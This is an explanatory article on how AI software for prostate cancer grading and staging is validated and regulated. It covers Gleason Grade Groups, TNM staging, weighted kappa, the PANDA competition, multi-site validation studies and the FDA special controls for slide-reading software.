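# Safety and validation requirements for AI that grades and stages cancer

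## Cancer grade, cancer stage and the regulation of software that reports them

Doctors describe a cancer mainly by its grade and stage. Grade is how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope, which doctors use as a sign of how aggressive the disease is. Stage is how far the cancer has spread in the body. Doctors base much of the treatment on the two together. Pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, have traditionally assigned the grade. Doctors determine the stage from physical examination, scans and, after surgery, the removed organ. Software can now do parts of this work from scanned slides, MRI scans and written reports. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom regulate most such software as medical devices, so manufacturers have to produce evidence that it works. The laboratories and clinicians who use it also have duties.

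The amount of evidence the software needs depends on what it reports and on what happens to the patient when the report is wrong. In prostate cancer, for example, a one-step difference in grade can change a man's care from regular check-ups to an offer of surgery.

### From the needle to the Grade Group

A hypothetical patient is 62 and otherwise healthy. A blood test measures his PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a protein that often rises with prostate cancer) at 7 nanograms per millilitre. His doctor examines the prostate with a finger and feels nothing unusual. An MRI scan shows a suspicious area, and a urologist takes twelve thin cores of tissue with a needle.

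The laboratory fixes the cores in formalin, embeds them in paraffin wax, slices them and stains the slices with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard dyes. A pathologist can read the glass slide directly, but software needs a whole slide image, a digital scan of the complete slide. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, specify this input for a prostate grading system and warn that differences between scanners have impaired the performance of AI models across several tissue types. An algorithm that grades well on one laboratory's images may do worse on another's, even when a pathologist would see no meaningful difference.

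Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. The Gleason system originally had five patterns, from 1 (nearest to normal) to 5. Specialists have since dropped patterns 1 and 2, so 3 is now the lowest, according to the European Association of Urology's prostate cancer guideline (EAU, 2026). The Gleason score is the sum of the most extensive pattern and the second most extensive. A pattern that appears alone counts twice, so pure pattern 3 scores 3+3=6. If a biopsy contains three patterns, the pathologist adds the most extensive to the highest, however little of the highest there is. A biopsy that is mostly pattern 4 with some pattern 3 scores 4+3=7, but if it also has a small patch of pattern 5, it scores 4+5=9, and software that overlooks the patch will report a score two points too low.

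Pathologists pool the scores into five Grade Groups, partly because cancers with the two kinds of 7 behave differently. According to Cancer Research UK's *Grade Groups of prostate cancer*, the cells in Grade Group 1 look similar to normal prostate cells and the cancer will probably grow very slowly, if at all, while the cells in Grade Group 5 look very abnormal. The review *Grading of prostatic adenocarcinoma* describes a study that tested the groups on 20,845 men who had their prostates removed. After five years, 96% of the men in Grade Group 1 were still free of biochemical recurrence (a PSA rise that signals returning cancer), compared with 26% of those in Grade Group 5.

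Biopsy grade also correlates with death from prostate cancer, though less neatly. *Oncological outcomes in an Australian cohort according to the new prostate cancer grade groupings*, a registry study of 4,268 men, reports that the risk of prostate cancer death was 2.2 times as high in Grade Group 2 as in Grade Group 1, 2.5 times as high in Grade Group 3 and 8.7 times as high in Grade Group 5. The difference between groups 2 and 3 is small enough to be due to chance.

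### Stage, and the awkward place of MRI

Most hospitals use the TNM system to describe a cancer's stage. The National Cancer Institute's *Cancer Staging*, a US government guide for patients, defines T as the extent of the main tumour, N as cancer in nearby lymph nodes and M as metastasis, meaning spread to distant parts of the body. A cancer keeps the stage it had at diagnosis even if it spreads later.

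In prostate cancer, a T1 tumour is one that a doctor cannot feel. A doctor can feel a T2 tumour, but it is confined to the gland. A T3 tumour has grown through the capsule around the gland or into the seminal vesicles, and a T4 tumour has invaded other neighbouring structures. The hypothetical patient's tumour is T1c because only a needle biopsy detected it. He has no sign of spread, so his cancer is staged T1c N0 M0.

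AJCC (2023), a set of teaching slides from the American Joint Committee on Cancer, requires the finger examination for the clinical T category and allows "no other options". Suppose a patient's MRI suggests that the tumour has broken through the capsule. In a nearly identical example from EAU, the tumour stays T1c and the MRI finding goes in a separate report. The newer ninth edition of TNM, from the Union for International Cancer Control (UICC), gives MRI a larger role. *Prostate tumours (ICD10 C61.9)*, NHS Digital's staging sheet for that edition in England, lets a clinician record the MRI-based category with a suffix, so the same patient could be recorded as T3a(mr).

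The suffix is easy to lose, and losing it could put a patient in the wrong risk group. AUA/ASTRO's *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2022, amended February 2026), the guideline of the American urologists' and radiation oncologists' societies, places any clinical T3 tumour in the high-risk group but does not accept MRI as a way of assigning T for that purpose. A program that printed a bare "T3a" from the scan could therefore move a low-risk man into the high-risk group. The convention may change. According to The ASCO Post's *MRI-Based T Staging Matches Traditional Clinical Staging in Localized Prostate Cancer*, Peyrottes and colleagues found that MRI staging predicted recurrence, metastasis and survival after surgery about as well as digital rectal examination did. That finding supports building MRI into future risk tables, but it does not justify using MRI staging in the current ones.

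Even the summary stage, given as a Roman numeral, depends on which staging system the hospital uses. For prostate cancer, the American (AJCC) system, reproduced in Merck Manuals' *AJCC/TNM Staging of Prostate Cancer*, includes PSA and Grade Group, while the UICC's clinical groups use only T, N and M. If someone misreads a stage I patient's Grade Group as 2 instead of 1, his AJCC stage changes to IIB but his UICC stage remains I. The Royal College of Pathologists' *Recommendation for the Working Group on Cancer Services* (2025) says British pathologists should generally prefer the UICC version where the two differ. A claim that software gets the stage right 95% of the time would mean little without the name and edition of the staging system.

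### What a wrong grade costs

Grade affects treatment mainly through risk groups. AUA/ASTRO define theirs by PSA, Grade Group, T category and the share of biopsy cores that contain cancer. In the table below, the invented patient always has a PSA of 7, T1c disease and cancer in three of his twelve cores, and only his Grade Group changes. The recurrence figures come from the surgical patients above, whose cancers were graded from the removed prostate.

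| Grade Group | Gleason score | Free of biochemical recurrence 5 years after surgery | American stage | AUA/ASTRO risk group and main options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 96% | I | Low: active surveillance preferred |
| 2 | 7 (3+4) | 88% | IIB | Favourable intermediate: active surveillance, radiotherapy or surgery |
| 3 | 7 (4+3) | 63% | IIC | Unfavourable intermediate: surgery, or radiotherapy with 4–6 months of hormone suppression |
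| 4 | 8 | 48% | IIC | High: surgery, or radiotherapy with 18–36 months of hormone suppression |
| 5 | 9–10 | 26% | IIIC | High: as for Grade Group 4 |

Active surveillance means regular PSA tests and repeat biopsies, with curative treatment delayed until the cancer shows signs of progressing. If Grade Group 1 is misread as 2, the clinician will discuss surgery and radiotherapy alongside surveillance instead of simply recommending surveillance, and some men will choose surgery or radiotherapy. The change is sharper between groups 2 and 3. At group 3, surveillance is no longer a main option, and the clinician should order scans for spread, which AUA/ASTRO advise against doing routinely for the lower groups. A group 3 cancer misread as group 2 may therefore also be under-staged, because no one scans for spread. Between groups 4 and 5, the main options stay the same. A single accuracy score that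 treats every one-step error alike does not reflect these differences.

The harms of overtreatment are fairly well known from ProtecT, a British trial that compared active monitoring, surgery and radiotherapy. In *Functional and quality of life outcomes of localised prostate cancer treatments*, Lane, Donovan and colleagues (2022) followed 2,565 participants for six years, grouped by the treatment they actually received. About 35% had erectile dysfunction before treatment. After six years, 85% had it after surgery, 74% after radiotherapy and 53% among men who stayed on monitoring. One man in five still needed at least one incontinence pad a day six years after surgery. Faecal incontinence affected 10% of men after radiotherapy, compared with 4% on monitoring. General physical and mental quality of life did not differ between the groups. The trial used open surgery and an older form of radiotherapy,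 and some men chose their treatment, so the exact percentages may not apply to patients today.

Undertreatment causes harm less often than overtreatment, and much later. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance* (Rodríguez-Parras, Román-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's results for its 1,643 randomised men at a median of 15 years. Prostate cancer had killed 3.1% of the monitoring group, 2.2% of the surgery group and 2.9% of the radiotherapy group, differences that chance could easily explain. Metastases had appeared in 9.4%, 4.7% and 5.0%, respectively. More than a third of the participants had intermediate- or high-risk disease, and the monitoring relied mostly on PSA, so the extra metastases give a rough idea of what happens when men who need treatment are monitored instead. Outcomes are far better when men are well selected for surveillance. In Canary PASS,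 an American surveillance cohort in which 90% of 2,155 men had Grade Group 1, the estimated ten-year risk was 1.4% for metastasis and 0.1% for death from prostate cancer.

The two errors also differ in how easily they can be corrected. The European guideline recommends another biopsy every two or three years for men on surveillance, which gives a second chance to catch a Grade Group 2 cancer misread as 1. If overgrading leads a surgeon to remove the prostate, the operation can't be reversed. However, a Grade Group 4 cancer misread as 1 could do considerable harm before the next biopsy. Many regrades would not change how a patient is managed. The review *Digital Pathology Allows for Global Second Opinions for Urologic Malignancies* includes a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which specialist re-reading disagreed with 44% of Gleason scores but would have altered management for only 10% of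 patients.

### How testers measure accuracy

The basic measures for a yes-or-no finding are sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test flags, and specificity is the share of benign cases that it leaves unflagged. Both measures also apply to other findings, such as whether a known cancer has progressed. For repeat MRI during surveillance, Rodríguez-Parras and colleagues cite a pooled sensitivity of 0.59 and specificity of 0.75, from 15 studies with 2,240 men in total.

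If 20 of 100 men on surveillance have cancers that have progressed, MRI with those figures would flag about 12 of them and miss 8. It would also flag 20 of the 80 men whose cancers had not changed, so 12 of the 32 flagged men would have progression. If only 5 of the 100 had progressed, the scan would flag about 27 men, and only 3 of them would have progression. Sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases, but the chance that a flagged man's cancer has progressed falls from about 38% to about 11%. It therefore matters whether the cases in a validation study resemble the patients a clinic will see.

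Grades are ordered categories, so testers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

All of these measures need a reference standard, the answer that the testers treat as correct. For grading, this is normally another pathologist's opinion, and Mulliqi and colleagues give a kappa range of 0.30 to 0.70 for agreement between pathologists. Under their plan, one experienced pathologist re-grades a sample of slides from every hospital, because otherwise a fall in the software's score at a new hospital might only reflect local grading habits.

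For men who have surgery, the removed prostate provides a firmer answer about grade. In *Diagnostic significance of reassessment of prostate biopsy specimens by experienced urological pathologists*, the original biopsy grade matched the surgical grade in 73 of 210 cases, and a specialist re-reading raised this to 105, or half. Alwahaibi (2026) notes in *Artificial intelligence in prostate biopsy* that needle cores sample only a small part of the gland. Neither a pathologist nor a program can grade tissue that the needle missed, so software can agree perfectly with experts on a biopsy slide and still give the wrong grade for the patient's cancer.

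Study designs also differ in whether they include the clinician. A standalone study tests the software by itself. Mulliqi and colleagues planned one, and deliberately excluded any interaction with a pathologist. In a reader study, clinicians judge cases with and without the software's help. The results can differ because a program that performs excellently alone adds nothing if pathologists ignore its correct warnings, and causes harm if they accept its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias.

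### Four outputs and the idea of intended use

Software in this field produces four main kinds of output, which products often combine. It can detect and locate cancer on a slide or scan, grade the cancer, stage it from images or the text of reports, or predict an outcome, such as the chance of metastasis within ten years. Good results for one output are weak evidence for another, because each has different validation requirements. Detection must be compared with a reliable diagnosis, and grading with a reference that accounts for disagreement among pathologists. Staging requires a named set of rules and information that a biopsy slide does not contain. A prostate core, for example, cannot show whether the cancer has spread to bone. Validating prediction requires patients with known outcomes, which usually means years of follow-up.

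Regulators decide this based on the intended use, the manufacturer's statement of what a device does, for whom and with what equipment. For one category of software, the US rule, eCFR's *Software algorithm device to assist users in digital pathology*, requires the label to name the type of specimen, the inputs and outputs, the intended users and the necessary equipment, such as the scanner and viewing software. The label must also state that the software is an adjunct to the user's own complete evaluation. For this category, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US device regulator, requires a study of the intended users working with and without the software.

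The category covers software that analyses scanned tissue slides to help a user reach a pathology diagnosis. It excludes a program that analyses prostate MRI, even if the code is similar. How a manufacturer words the intended use therefore has legal consequences. The same neural network could highlight suspicious glands for a pathologist or forecast a patient's risk of death, but these are different claims with different burdens of proof. Intended use also limits what the evidence covers. A laboratory can no longer rely on the original validation if it swaps in a scanner the label does not list, or runs the software on surgical specimens when the maker tested it on needle biopsies.

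### Who checks what

Several parties check this software, but none of them covers every step from algorithm to patient. In the United States, the FDA itself examines the manufacturer's evidence against the intended use. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency oversees medical devices and enforces the rules. The European Union leaves much of the examination to notified bodies, which are private organisations authorised to certify devices under EU law. A notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence and quality system but does not decide whether a hospital should buy the product.

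Laboratory accreditors assess the laboratories that use the software. The College of American Pathologists accredits many US laboratories, and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service accredits those in Britain. Their inspectors check whether the laboratory has shown that a test works on its own equipment and whether competent staff run it. This assessment is separate from the decision to allow a product onto the market.

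Health services decide separately whether to adopt software that is legal to sell. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on whether a technology offers enough benefit for its cost, and it can withhold its recommendation. NICE also writes clinical guidance, and differences from other countries' guidance can cause problems for software used in more than one country. NICE's *Quality statement 2* includes Gleason 6 cancers with a PSA below 10 in the lowest British risk group at any stage from T1 to T2, while the American low-risk group stops at T2a. A man with a Grade Group 1 (Gleason 6) tumour that his doctor can feel in both lobes of the prostate (T2c) could therefore be in the lowest risk group in England and at intermediate risk in the United States, even though the slide and the correct grade are the same.

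The clinician who signs the report checks the individual case. For slide-reading software in the US category above, this clinician is a pathologist, who does the full standard evaluation of the slide and uses the program's output as a supplement.

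## Gleason grading programs: measuring accuracy when pathologists disagree

Testing a grading program requires correct grades to compare against, but many prostate biopsies have no agreed grade. Mulliqi and colleagues give a kappa of 0.30 to 0.70 for agreement between pathologists, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status* puts typical agreement among expert urological pathologists higher, at about 0.79.

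Grading also varies in routine practice. *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026) cites a Dutch study of 35,258 patients that compared how often laboratories assigned Grade Group 1. More than half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average, and in 71% of them, pathologists in the same laboratory differed significantly from one another. A man's chance of being diagnosed with Grade Group 1 disease may therefore depend partly on which laboratory receives his biopsy.

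Published kappas differ in large part because studies choose different slides, so there is no single level of "expert agreement" for a program to reach. Ji and colleagues compared three specialists on 548 cancerous biopsy cores that two of them had already graded differently. Each specialist's average agreement with the other two was between 0.57 and 0.67. On 347 cores picked at random, with two of the same three specialists, average agreement was between 0.90 and 0.94.

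### Whose grade counts as correct

The simplest reference standard is one experienced pathologist. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2025) chose this standard for slides from 14 Swedish regions. Their protocol, *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, explains that several pathologists had graded overlapping parts of the collection, and that using one reader throughout makes the regions comparable. However, a program can score well by reproducing that reader's good and bad habits.

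*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes PANDA, an international grading competition. One specialist graded both the Swedish training slides and the whole European external test set, so part of the programs' European score may reflect how well they had learned that specialist's way of grading.

Using a panel reduces the effect of any one pathologist's habits. Two specialists from a panel of six graded each biopsy in PANDA's American test set, and a third read the ones on which they disagreed. Pairwise agreement on the panel was 0.907. When European specialists graded American slides and vice versa, each group's majority vote agreed with the other group's reference grades at about 0.94, so a carefully run panel gives a fairly reproducible answer. But the six panel members had 18 to 34 years of specialist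 experience, and most patients' slides are not read by pathologists with that much. A majority vote also gives a single grade to a slide on which experts disagree, so a program that matches the minority's grade is penalized as much as it would be for the same error on an obvious slide.

Grades can be checked against what later happens to the patient, which does not depend on anyone's reading of the slide. Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, summarise a study by Oliveira and colleagues of 777 men who had their prostates removed. Software grades and pathologists' grades predicted metastasis equally well, both with a C-index of 0.77. Roughly, this means that in 77% of pairs of men whose outcomes could be ranked, the man who did worse had the worse grade, compared with 50% for random guessing.

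*Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that validation must eventually move to patient outcomes. The maker of ArteraAI Prostate, an authorised product that predicts risk, tested it against outcomes. Outcomes are an imprecise test of grades, though, because metastasis takes years to appear and treatment prevents some of it. A man with a correctly graded Group 4 cancer may therefore never relapse. Outcomes can show whether a program's grades sort patients as well as pathologists' grades do, but not whether it misread a particular slide.

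### Weighted kappa, worked by hand

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreements that occurred with those that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i, j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i, j)]

Here i is the reference grade and j is the program's grade. O is the number of slides with that pair of grades. E is the number expected if the two sets of grades were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of slides. Some textbooks also divide every squared difference by a constant, but the constant cancels out.

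Suppose a program grades 100 cancer slides, 20 from each Grade Group. It grades every slide from groups 3, 4 and 5 correctly but separates group 1 from group 2 no better than chance.

| Reference grade | Program: 1 | Program: 2 | Program: 3 | Program: 4 | Program: 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
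| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The program makes 20 errors of one grade each, and each error has a weight of 1² = 1, so the top of the fraction is 20. By chance, each of the 25 cells would hold 20 × 20 ÷ 100 = 4 slides. The squared differences over all the cells add up to 100, so the bottom is 4 × 100 = 400. Kappa is 1 − 20/400 = 0.95, which is an excellent score even though the program can't tell group 1 from group 2.

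If the 20 errors fall between groups 1 and 3 instead, ten in each direction, each has a weight of 2² = 4, the top of the fraction becomes 80, and kappa falls to 0.80. The same number of errors now puts kappa four times as far below 1. Unweighted kappa, which counts all errors alike, would be 0.75 in both cases.

Benign slides raise kappa further. If the first program also reads 100 benign slides, which count as grade 0, and gets them all right, the top of the fraction stays at 20 but the bottom grows to 1,300. Kappa therefore rises from 0.95 to 0.98, although the program is no better at grading cancer. A validation report should include the full table of grades and a separate kappa for the cancers so that readers can see this effect.

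### The PANDA competition

The PANDA competition ran on Kaggle for three months in 2020. Its organisers collected 12,625 slide images from six sites in the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States, and released 10,616 of them to 1,290 developers. They then ran programs from 15 selected teams on slides the developers had never seen. Average kappa was 0.931 on slides from the same sources as the training data, 0.862 on external slides from the United States and 0.868 on external slides from Europe.

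The higher figure overstates the programs' accuracy, because the organisers chose the 15 teams partly for their results on those same internal slides. But the programs also had real trouble with unfamiliar benign tissue. Specificity for a representative program fell from 92.9% on the internal slides to 84.3% on the European external set and 75.2% on the American one. At 75.2%, the program would have labelled about 63 of the 254 benign American biopsies as cancer, mostly as Grade Group 1.

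Bulten and colleagues also compared the programs with general pathologists. On 70 Dutch cases, 13 pathologists from eight countries scored 0.765 for agreement with the specialist reference, and the programs scored 0.876. On 237 American cases, the programs and 20 American pathologists performed about equally well. The Dutch slides came from a hospital that had also supplied training slides, so the American result is probably the better guide to how the programs would perform in a new laboratory.

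### Larger and harder tests

Mulliqi and colleagues planned a much larger validation across multiple sites. Their protocol required a design freeze, after which nobody could adjust the program, and separated three kinds of test data. Internal data came from a laboratory and scanner used in training, partly external data from a scanner used in training, and fully external data from a laboratory and scanner that were both new to the program. *Foundation Models* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, which cover more than 100,000 biopsies from 7,342 patients at 15 sites in 11 countries. The study compared a program trained specifically to grade prostate cancer with two built on foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on very large collections of tissue images. Given enough graded slides, the specialised program did as well or better, with fewer clinically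 significant grading errors and less variation between scanners.

Its kappa still varied by site, ranging from 0.62 to 0.90 across the European external sites, according to Muhammad Ali and colleagues. Boman, Mulliqi and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of tissue detection on diagnostic artificial intelligence algorithms*, report site-by-site figures for the same grading model, including 0.91 on 1,884 slides from Lodz in Poland and 0.68 on 102 slides from Aarhus in Denmark. The Aarhus sample is small, with a confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.81, and local grading habits may explain some of the gap, but the average across sites is still a poor guide to the model's performance in Aarhus.

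Ji and colleagues then tested this program on 10,366 cores from 1,028 men in ProMort, a Swedish archive of biopsies from 1998 to 2015. The laboratories and scanner were new to the program. Sensitivity for cancer was 96–97% and specificity was 92–93%. Kappa was 0.86 in both parts of the archive, but about 60% of the cores were benign. On the cancers alone, kappa was 0.71 in one part and 0.68 in the other. The program's grades varied most on Grade Group 3 cores, ranging from 2 to 5.

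ProMort also made it possible to check the program's grades against deaths, because its designers had matched men who died of prostate cancer with men who did not. For this check, the program gave each man one grade from all his slides. Compared with men in Grade Group 1, the risk of death from prostate cancer was 1.27 times as high in group 2 (a difference that chance could explain) and 1.98 times as high in group 3. Within group 5 it was between 4.7 and 6.8 times as high, depending on the Gleason score. So the grades carry information about prognosis. But the program graded 58 of the 965 men as benign, although all 965 had been diagnosed with prostate cancer, and 18 of the 58 died of it. Ji and colleagues think this group probably includes missed cancers. They had no comparable patient-level grades from pathologists, so it is unknown whether pathologists would have done better on the same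 slides.

Most of this evidence comes from Europe, but Muhammad Ali and colleagues tested the specialised program and two foundation-model versions on 339 slides from 185 patients in Erbil, in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq. The specialised program's kappa against the main pathologist was 0.87 overall and 0.64 on the cancers. On 59 slides that three pathologists graded, average agreement was 0.801 between software and pathologists and 0.799 between pathologists. The 95% intervals were wide, at about 0.61 to 0.90 for the software and 0.64 to 0.91 for the pathologists, so a study of this size could easily miss a sizeable difference. The whole collection contained only seven Grade Group 1 slides, too few to test the boundary with Grade Group 2.

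Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, tested a different program on 150 slides from India. Several of the researchers work for Qritive, the Singapore company that developed the program. Eleven pathologists read the same slides without AI, and two urological specialists set the reference by consensus. The program found all 109 cancers and wrongly flagged three of the 41 benign slides. The pathologists' majority view missed two small low-grade cancers and wrongly flagged two benign slides. Zero misses in 109 is encouraging, but the program's true miss rate could still be nearly 3%.

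The grades were much less convincing. Quadratic weighted kappa against the two specialists was 0.87, but unweighted kappa was 0.53. Both figures appear to include the benign slides. Of the 109 cancers, the program matched the reference grade exactly in 57 and graded 47 of the other 52 too high. It got none of the four Grade Group 1 slides right. It graded 16 of the 24 Grade Group 2 slides as Grade Group 3, which would mean surveillance was no longer a main option for those 16 men.

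The overall kappas from these studies are strikingly alike:

| Test set | Slides or cores | Benign | Reference standard | Overall kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulten and colleagues, United States | 741 | 34% | Specialist panel, majority | 0.86 |
| Bulten and colleagues, Europe | 330 | 33% | One specialist | 0.87 |
| Ji and colleagues, ProMort I | 2,093 | 56% | One specialist | 0.86 |
| Ji and colleagues, ProMort II | 8,273 | 61% | One specialist | 0.86 |
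| Muhammad Ali and colleagues | 339 | 48% | One general pathologist | 0.87 |
| Saraf and colleagues | 150 | 27% | Two specialists, consensus | 0.87 |

We can't conclude from the kappas that the programs are equally good, because the mix of grades differs a lot between the groups of patients. Muhammad Ali and colleagues warn against comparing kappas directly between such groups.

### Missing tissue, scanners, stains and rare tumours

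A program has to find the tissue on a slide before it can grade it. Boman and colleagues ran the same grading model twice on 18,848 slides from a collection produced by nine scanner models. One run used a simple threshold to separate tissue from background, and the other used a neural network. Among 3,459 cancer slides with their own reference grade, the program's grade differed between the two runs on 120, or 3.5%. The threshold led to the right grade on 44 of these and the neural network on 45, so the choice of method barely changed average accuracy, but the differences could be serious for individual patients. In one case, the threshold missed an entire large piece of tissue, and the program graded a Grade Group 2 cancer as benign.

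A pathologist who saw only the final grade would not know this, so Boman and colleagues suggest showing the outline of the tissue that the program analysed. They concluded that there was no large overall difference between the methods because the confidence intervals overlapped at every site, but this check can miss a real difference when both methods are tested on the same slides. At a French site, kappa was 0.86 with the neural network and 0.72 with the threshold, a gap that a laboratory would want to investigate. The comparison also left out 140 slides on which one or both methods had found no tissue.

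Scanners affected the specialised program less than older work might suggest. Muhammad Ali and colleagues scanned the Iraqi slides on three machines, and the program's grades had an average agreement of 0.956 between scanners. Most of the differences were of one grade, such as 2 instead of 3.

The Iraqi study was a weaker test of staining because the older slides had faded, so the researchers cut and stained new ones from the stored tissue. ProMort used the original slides. The specialised program's kappa was 0.83 on the oldest slides and 0.87 on the newest, while the programs built on foundation models lost more accuracy on older slides. In the Indian study, where laboratories stained the slides by hand, folds, air bubbles and poor staining caused many of the errors. The program graded two benign slides as Grade Group 5, one because of a fold and the other because of a staining fault.

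Overlap between training and test data, by contrast, raises scores. Laboratories usually process the cores from one man's biopsy together. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, a program can do well by recognising features of that patient or batch. Mulliqi and colleagues therefore kept all of a patient's slides in the same set, and they regard even internal tests on new patients as optimistic. Saraf and colleagues call their test set external, but its slides came through the same biobank and scanner as the training slides. Under the stricter definitions in the multi-site protocol, it would be partly external at best.

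Leaving out difficult material also raises scores. Boman and colleagues excluded two collections of rare tumour variants that do not fit the normal grades. Saraf and colleagues excluded slides with severe folding or staining problems. They also trained their program to treat intraductal carcinoma (cancer growing inside the existing ducts) as ordinary pattern 4, so it can't report that finding separately. These choices are defensible in a study, but a working laboratory receives such slides with no warning that the program was never tested on them. Buyers often can't look up how a product performs on them, either. Ji and colleagues' protocol cites a review of 26 digital pathology AI products with regulatory clearance, which found that only 42% had a peer-reviewed external validation.

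### Is matching the average pathologist enough?

*Morphology Predicts Grade, Transcriptomics Predicts Nodal Status* treats the experts' 0.79 as a realistic reference point for automated systems. There is a good case for this. No program can agree fully with three pathologists who have given three different grades, and requiring near-perfect agreement with one of them would mean requiring the program to copy that person's quirks. Many patients also have no access to a specialist, so their alternative to software is a general pathologist. PANDA's international group of general pathologists scored below the programs.

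The argument is weak because two readers with the same average agreement can make very different mistakes. The Indian program's kappa of 0.87 would beat most pathologists', yet in nine out of ten of its errors it graded the cancer too high. Pathologists can also grade too high. Saraf and colleagues cite a study of 96 biopsies in which expert review lowered the grade in three-quarters of the discordant cases. But pathologists differ in how strong this bias is, and a colleague's second opinion can correct the first. A program applies the same bias to every slide in every hospital that installs it, and running it again gives the same grade.

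A second program may not help much if it tends to make the same errors as the first. In the Iraqi study, the specialised program confused benign tissue with cancer of Grade Group 2 or higher on five slides, judged against both main pathologists. At least one of the other two programs made a similarly serious error on each of these slides. All three programs had trained on the same Scandinavian slides. The five slides may also simply have been hard to grade, because a third pathologist who re-read them without seeing the earlier grades found no such error by the specialised program on four of them. However, he re-read only slides on which at least two programs had erred, so his readings could raise the software's score but not lower it.

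It is reasonable to require a grading program to at least match the average pathologist, as long as both read the same slides and the study is large enough to detect a difference that would matter to patients. The results should also show how often each puts a case on the wrong side of the boundaries between Grade Groups 1, 2 and 3, where treatment changes most. By that standard, the evidence up to 2026 is good for finding cancer but considerably weaker for grading it. It also comes from studies that tested the software on its own. Only studies of pathologists using the software, such as Articulate Pro in three English hospital trusts, can show how often they correct its grades or accept its mistakes.

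## Paige Prostate and Ibex: the US rules for software that finds cancer on slides

The FDA has authorised two programs that help pathologists find prostate cancer on scanned biopsy slides: Paige Prostate, from Paige.AI, in September 2021, and Galen Second Read, from the Israeli company Ibex Medical Analytics, in January 2025. Neither assigns a grade, but the evidence for them includes a comparison of pathologists reading the same slides with and without the software, which the grading studies above lack.

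### How a new kind of device reaches the US market

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes, with the strictest rules for class III. Any device not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, whatever its risk, according to the FDA's order on slide-reading software in the Federal Register (2023). Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding form of review, but manufacturers of moderate-risk devices can avoid it in two ways.

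If a similar device is already on the market, the manufacturer can file a 510(k), which must show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one, known as the predicate. If there is no suitable predicate, the manufacturer can file a De Novo request, which asks the FDA to put a new type of device in class I or II. If the FDA agrees, the device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k)s. If the FDA declines, the device stays in class III and the company cannot legally sell it. FDA guidance gives a lack of performance data as one possible reason for declining.

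General controls, such as registering the device and following good manufacturing practice, apply to all three classes. Class II devices need more than these, so the FDA can add special controls for each type of device. Special controls are binding requirements that every later device of that type must also meet.

The FDA received Paige.AI's De Novo request on 31 December 2020 and granted it on 21 September 2021. It published the special controls as a regulation, 21 CFR 864.3750, in February 2023. The College of American Pathologists' *FDA Down Classifies AI Software Algorithm Devices* describes the effect as a less burdensome route to market for later manufacturers.

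### What 21 CFR 864.3750 requires

The FDA reviews slide-reading software as an in vitro diagnostic because the slides come from tissue specimens. According to *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), an analysis by the US regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reviewers therefore consider the stains, scanners and laboratory methods used to produce the images as well as the algorithm. Much of the regulation deals with how the images are produced.

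According to the eCFR, the labelling must include the intended use, a description of the algorithm, recommended training for users, instructions for dealing with malfunctions and a summary of the performance tests. The manufacturer must break the test results down by factors that could affect them, such as patient demographics, user experience and scanner. It must also describe situations in which the software may fail, including any that result from gaps in the training or test data. A laboratory that often receives poor-quality slides can therefore check for a warning about them before buying the software.

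The training data must represent the conditions in which people will use the software. The regulation's examples include different ways of fixing and processing tissue, difficult cases, multiple sites and varied patients. The FDA seems to apply this flexibly. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, an online record that reproduces the FDA's decision summary, shows that all 33,543 training images came from cases that one US institution prepared and diagnosed between 2013 and 2017. About 82% of the images were from White patients and 8% from Black patients. Paige.AI used 10,605 images of slides from outside laboratories, but only to test the program during development.

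Manufacturers then have to run two standalone tests, which the regulation calls analytical studies. One checks whether the software points to the right place on the slide, within a distance fixed in advance. The other, a precision study, uses repeated scans of the same slides to check whether the answer changes between scans, scanners, operators and sites. Both must include the full range of difficult cases the software is likely to encounter.

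The regulation requires a reader study with enough cases from relevant subgroups for the FDA to calculate a confidence interval for each, but it does not limit how wide the interval can be. Paige's reader study included cancer slides from only 14 Black patients. Even if the pathologists had missed none of those cancers, the true miss rate in this group could still have been nearly 20%.

The remaining requirements deal with the software as a computer system. The manufacturer must provide backup and recovery functions, a diagram of how the parts of the system communicate, and a risk management plan that covers threats such as lost images, altered metadata and security flaws in other companies' software. These are clinical risks too, because a laboratory could act on a correct result for the wrong patient if someone altered an image's label.

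None of these requirements sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity. Performance must be "acceptable, as determined by FDA", and the number of validation slides must be "appropriate". Innolitics lists the acceptance criterion for Paige's main results as "not specified".

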